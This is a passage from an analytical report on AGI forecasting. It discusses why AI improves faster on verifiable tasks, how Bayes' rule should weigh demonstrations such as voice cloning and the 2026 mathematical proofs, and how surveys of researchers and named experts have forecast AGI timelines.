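*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A program can score a piece of code in seconds, but it can't score a choice of research topic, which a person might need years to judge.

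Several results suggest that models still struggle where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, although that had only about a year of earlier data. Kapoor and colleagues had agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers rejected. In its November tests, METR had models design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

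The first of those METR tests sets a high standard. Most people, including many good programmers, couldn't design an evaluation that METR would want either.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. That doesn't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, because a gap can widen while both sides improve. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour on checkable tasks and six minutes on open-ended ones, and both then grow 27-fold. The difference grows from 54 minutes to more than 24 hours, but the ratio is still ten to one. Whether the gap has grown therefore depends on whether it means the difference or the ratio, and a fair test would measure both kinds of task on the same scale over time. Naam's comparison is the closest to such a test here, and it suggests that even the ratio is rising, but it relies on converted scores.

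The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with the explanation. No program can decide whether an animation would satisfy a client, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. EngDesign also fits the explanation poorly, for the opposite reason. A simulator could check every analog circuit, but the models still failed them all in 2025, even with ten rounds of feedback.

An "open-ended" task can be hard because only a person can judge the result, or because nobody has said what the result should be and the model has to decide what is worth doing. A freelance project is mostly hard in the first way, since the client has written a brief. Writing a research paper or creating a new evaluation is hard in both ways. Models have recently improved quickly at tasks where a person sets the goal, whether or not a program can check the answer, but they look much weaker when they have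 to choose the goal themselves.

The ease of checking answers still affects how developers train models, and it probably explains why code improved first. But the machining and analog circuit cases suggest that a shortage of written examples can limit models even when a simulator is available.

### Weaknesses that vanish and weaknesses that last

When a weakness disappears within a year, the existing approach to AI was able to overcome it, possibly with more training or better tools, and anyone who said such systems couldn't do the task was wrong. The score of 2.5% in October 2025 mostly measured the state of the models at that time, so it didn't prove that language models can't do real jobs.

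When a failure disappears, it doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more general, since the developer may have trained it for that task. One way to tell is to look at tasks nobody had singled out. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on every benchmark for which Anthropic lists both, from reading charts to robotics, which looks more like a broad improvement than a fix for one particular failure. However, Anthropic chose the benchmarks, and companies rarely publicize benchmarks on which a new model did worse.

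A lasting weakness is stronger evidence of a deep flaw in the technology when people have tried hard to fix it. For two years, Karvonen saw essentially no improvement in how well models from OpenAI and Anthropic could see the brass part. Then a Google model of the same general kind did much better, which suggests that the technology itself wasn't the obstacle. The companies may never have made machining a priority, because it matters little to most chatbot users.

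The household robot that Brooks was still waiting for in 2026 is a different case, because roboticists have worked on it for decades. A failure that persists despite so much money and effort is good evidence that something important is missing, though the missing part could be in the robot's hands and sensors as much as in its software.

Under the usual definition, a system with even one serious and lasting weakness at a cognitive task is not an AGI. Planning a machinist's cuts is a cognitive task, though the manual skill of making them is not. Deciding which problem to work on is also a cognitive task, and in November 2026 models were still much worse at it than at solving problems they were given.

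## How far should one demonstration change a forecast?

Someone who hears a convincing voice clone, or reads that a model has proved a famous theorem, has to decide how much to change their forecast of AGI. Bayes' rule gives an exact way to calculate this from three numbers: how likely the person thought fast progress was before learning of the feat, how likely the feat was if progress is fast, and how likely it was if progress is slow.

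### The rule and two examples

Let H be the claim that AI is making fast general progress, and E the feat:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The odds on H after the feat equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the feat if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

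The numbers in the next two examples are made up for illustration. Suppose a person gives fast general progress a 30% chance. Out of 100 possible worlds, 30 would then have fast progress and 70 slow progress.

An expected feat has a probability of 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.8 if it is slow. If progress is fast in 30 of 100 possible worlds, the feat happens in 27 of those 30 and in 56 of the 70 slow ones. Progress is therefore fast in 27 of the 83 worlds where the feat happens, so the person's belief that progress is fast should rise from 30% to about 33%.

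A surprising feat has a probability of 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. It happens in 18 of the 30 fast worlds and 7 of the 70 slow ones, so belief in fast progress should rise to 18 out of 25, or 72%. This feat is less likely than the expected one in a fast world, but it is much stronger evidence because it would be so unusual in a slow world.

The same arithmetic applies if the expected feat had not happened. Only 3 fast worlds and 14 slow ones would fit that result, so the probability of a fast world should fall to 18%. The absence of an expected feat can lower a forecast by far more than its appearance can raise it.

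In January 2023, specialists expected voice cloning to work because they knew of the 2018 systems and the commercial demand for better speech. They might have given it a probability of 0.9 if the approach leads to general intelligence and 0.8 if it doesn't, or two numbers even closer together. Failure by everyone to achieve it by 2026 would have been a good reason to doubt the whole approach.

### Three corrections

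Companies choose which feats to show. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 things, each with a 30% chance of working in a fast world and a 10% chance in a slow one. If an outsider picked one of them in advance and it worked, a 30% belief in the fast world should rise to 56%. But if the laboratory tries all 20 and shows the public one success, belief should rise only to 33%, even though the audience sees the same video, because the laboratory will have a success to show in 99.9% of fast worlds and 88% of slow ones. Publishing the number of attempts would fix most of the problem, because a fast world would typically produce six successes and a slow one two. That is why it matters how many gadgets Fable 5.2 designed before three of them worked.

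Repeated feats can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Ten expected feats would together raise a 30% belief to 58% if they were independent. But once token prediction had worked for one set of voices, it was very likely to work for the next in either kind of world, so the many voice cloners since VALL-E amount to little more than one piece of evidence. A new feat adds more when it could easily have failed despite the earlier successes.

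Critics also choose which results to post. A critic who tries 200 requests on a model that gets 98% of requests right has a 98% chance of finding at least one failure, and is practically certain to find one if the model gets 80% right. A single screenshot of a failure therefore does almost nothing to tell the two models apart. Karvonen's brass part is better evidence than a prompt invented to defeat one particular model, because Karvonen gave every model the same part.

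Some weaknesses stay hidden because nobody tests for them. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, points out that people test AI on what is easy to test, such as passing the bar exam rather than practising law, and that the same tasks are the easiest to train on. It imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot seems about to win every event until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate, and that it can't react to other people at all.

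A reader objected that several of the essay's examples had little to do with intelligence. An AI couldn't troubleshoot a struggling team, the reader argued, mainly because nobody had given it the team's emails. The objection looks stronger now that agents complete some real freelance projects. But the Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, so the essay's warning about untested events still applies.

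### What researchers predicted about voices

Forecasts are useful here because they show how surprising a feat seemed before anyone knew the result. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. They asked some of them when AI would be able to turn a written passage into a recording that an expert listener couldn't distinguish from a voice actor's. The 43 who got that question gave it an even chance within nine years, by 2025.

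The survey also covered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than AGI as this report uses the term, because it includes manual work. Respondents gave it an even chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061.

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked a much larger group the same questions and some new ones (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The dates below are when respondents thought there was a 50% chance.

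| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | 2033 at the latest | Close to met by 2024 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Famous problems solved in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | not asked | 2050 | 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2047 | Not yet |

The voice forecast was about right. VALL-E 2 matched human recordings on two standard tests in 2024, and in other experiments listeners were bad at telling AI voices from real ones. Those listeners weren't experts and the clips were short, so AI may not strictly have met the milestone. But someone who shared the researchers' views in 2016 could have heard a flawless synthetic actor in 2025 and still expected high-level machine intelligence around 2061, because the voice appeared roughly when they had predicted.

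VALL-E came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so they also show how researchers' views changed around its release. In the later journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the answers of people who had to name a year for each milestone. The expected wait for the voice milestone shortened by about two years, though the margin of error includes no change. The expected wait for publishable theorems stayed the same. Over the same period, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out by then and are much more likely causes than VALL-E.

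Researchers don't seem to derive their AGI dates from narrow milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. Yet people who answered both surveys moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. Grace and colleagues report the reverse pattern in 2023, when forecasts for 15 of 18 milestones were later than in 2016 but the forecast for high-level machine intelligence was earlier. The surveys involved different people, which may explain some of the changes.

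The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of progress does. In 2023, people asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing said in 17 years on average, while people asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. When the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that the headline dates also depend on how analysts turn each person's few answers into a curve and then combine the curves.

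### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

Forecasters did worse on the progress of the past 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions from several groups with what happened. AI experts expected too little progress, and the general public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) expected even less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

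Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. They were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

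Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so selection is a concern here too. It is a smaller concern for the formal predictions, because the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, had set the questions in advance. Three of the five results fell within the range Todd had given, and the other two were far above it.

Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. If so, it happened much earlier than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the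 chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict this kind of progress. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" at the time. Schmidt deserves credit for a bold prediction, but thousands of people make forecasts about AI, and some of the bold ones will come true by luck. His next forecast deserves some extra weight, but less than if someone had singled him out before this one came true.

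### What makes a feat informative?

Five features make a feat less likely in a slow world, and so more informative.

- It is new. If the answer was already on the internet, a model might have found it there.
- It is broad. One system that succeeds at many unrelated tasks is harder to explain by a trick that works on only one of them.
- Nobody trained the system specially for it. Enough targeted work can produce an isolated skill in a slow world too.
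- Independent people have checked it. Otherwise the feat may be an exaggeration or a mistake.
- Someone predicted it, or at least chose the test, beforehand. This limits how far a company or a critic can select the result.

VALL-E's voice cloning was narrow and only partly new. The model was trained only to produce speech, and its developers ran the main tests themselves. The five pictures in the image bet provided a more independent test, because the two sides had written down the prompts three years earlier.

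A surprising demonstration should raise belief in a fast world only if it was more likely to happen in a fast world than in a slow one. In another example with 1,000 possible worlds, 300 are fast, and a feat happens in 70 of the 1,000. If 56 of those 70 are fast, seeing the feat should raise belief in a fast world from 30% to 80%. If only 21 are fast, belief should stay at 30%, even though the feat is just as rare.

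### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős guessed that this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and the model showed that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

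In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator here is a rule that moves every point of a space in a regular way. When a globe spins, for example, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space has a similar subspace, and the model constructed an operator that doesn't have one. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a version of it passed computer proof checkers, which verify every step.

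These results are far more informative than a voice clone. They can't be copies of existing solutions, because there were none, and the checking was unusually strict. Mathematicians had also picked out the problems long before AI could attempt them, so no company could choose an easy problem and claim afterwards that it was famous. The Millennium Prize list, for example, dates from 2000, and six of its seven problems were still open at the start of 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI helped to produce a machine-verified proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

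The proofs are less convincing as evidence of breadth, or of ability without special training. They cover several branches of mathematics, which is broad for a mathematician but still one kind of work. Both models were internal, so outsiders can't see how much their developers had trained them on mathematics. The results also come from a small number of similar models, so Todd's count of hundreds of solved problems by October doesn't provide hundreds of separate reasons to expect AGI. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, which fits the evidence that models are weaker at choosing a goal than at reaching one.

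How far the proofs should change a forecast of AGI therefore depends on what else could explain them. One possibility is that AI is improving very fast wherever a computer can check the answer and slowly everywhere else. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that someone gives that a 30% chance, fast general progress another 30%, and slow progress everywhere 40%, and that the proofs had a 20% chance of happening in either fast case and a 1% chance in the slow one. After the proofs, the two fast cases have a probability of about 48% each and the slow one about 3%. The proofs nearly rule out slow progress everywhere, but they don't help distinguish between the two fast cases because they were equally likely in both. AI's performance on work that only a person can judge, such as running a project or choosing a research question, would be a better way to tell those two apart.

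### The Einstein test

Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test that does well on novelty. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala describes training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The cut-off is meant to keep the answer out of the training data. Physicists could check the result easily because they already know the right equations, and Hassabis has named the target in advance.

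The people running the test would know the answer and could give hints without meaning to. A later editor's footnote in a scanned book might reveal Einstein's theory. If the researchers trained 50 versions and searched thousands of pages of output for something like his equations, a success would be much weaker evidence than one on the first attempt. The researchers would need to decide on the training data, the instructions and the number of attempts beforehand.

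Even in a well-run test, a pass would change the forecast much more than a failure. Suppose a model had a 30% chance of passing if AI is making fast general progress and a 1% chance if it isn't. A pass would raise a 30% belief in fast general progress to 93%, but a failure would lower it only to 23%. There is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a capable kind of system might fail for lack of data. Almost every human would fail too, so an AI could be human-level without passing.

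### Current forecasts

Kanchwala reports that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the reported remarks he says "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but he doesn't attribute the change to any particular result. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

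Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a provisional 65% chance in November that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a lower standard than matching the best experts. Hassabis and Legg come from the same company and probably see much of the same unpublished work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected forecasters would be.

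| Forecast | What it is about | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Khoja, 2025 | Over 95% on the Hendrycks definition | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | "Rapid" progress | 23% by 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 |
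| Marcus | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 |
| Bouchard, 2025 | AGI | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |

The "rapid" scenario in the LEAP survey includes AI that writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The 23% comes from *Introducing LEAP*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter argued that it misreports the experts' answers. Both the LEAP panel and the researchers in the 2023 survey answered before the proofs of 2026, so neither row is a good guide to what experts think now.

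The sceptics cite different evidence. Bouchard relies on how slowly AI learns and on the physical limits to making models larger. Marcus points to unreliable performance on open-ended tasks. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi questions the step from "AI keeps doing new tasks" to "AI will soon do truly original ones". Tsvi doesn't rule out AGI within ten years but thinks many people are far too confident of it. Tsvi's reasons are that models did badly on novel tasks, needed much more data than people do, and contained far more knowledge than they could use.

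Tsvi's opponent in that debate, Abram, gave about even odds of self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Abram's main evidence was that developers had changed their methods whenever the old ones ran into limits. Training on human feedback had produced ChatGPT, and then training on problems with checkable answers produced the reasoning models. Abram agreed that the models of the time were weak at original work, and said their attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a basic logical error. That weakness has since largely disappeared, which favours Abram on this point. But models still need a great deal of data, which is the more important objection for anyone who, like Chollet, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

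Marcus and Legg disagree, though both forecasts run to the end of 2027. Both may still turn out to be right, because a system could do most of what a typical person can and still fall well short of a full score under the definition Marcus helped write.
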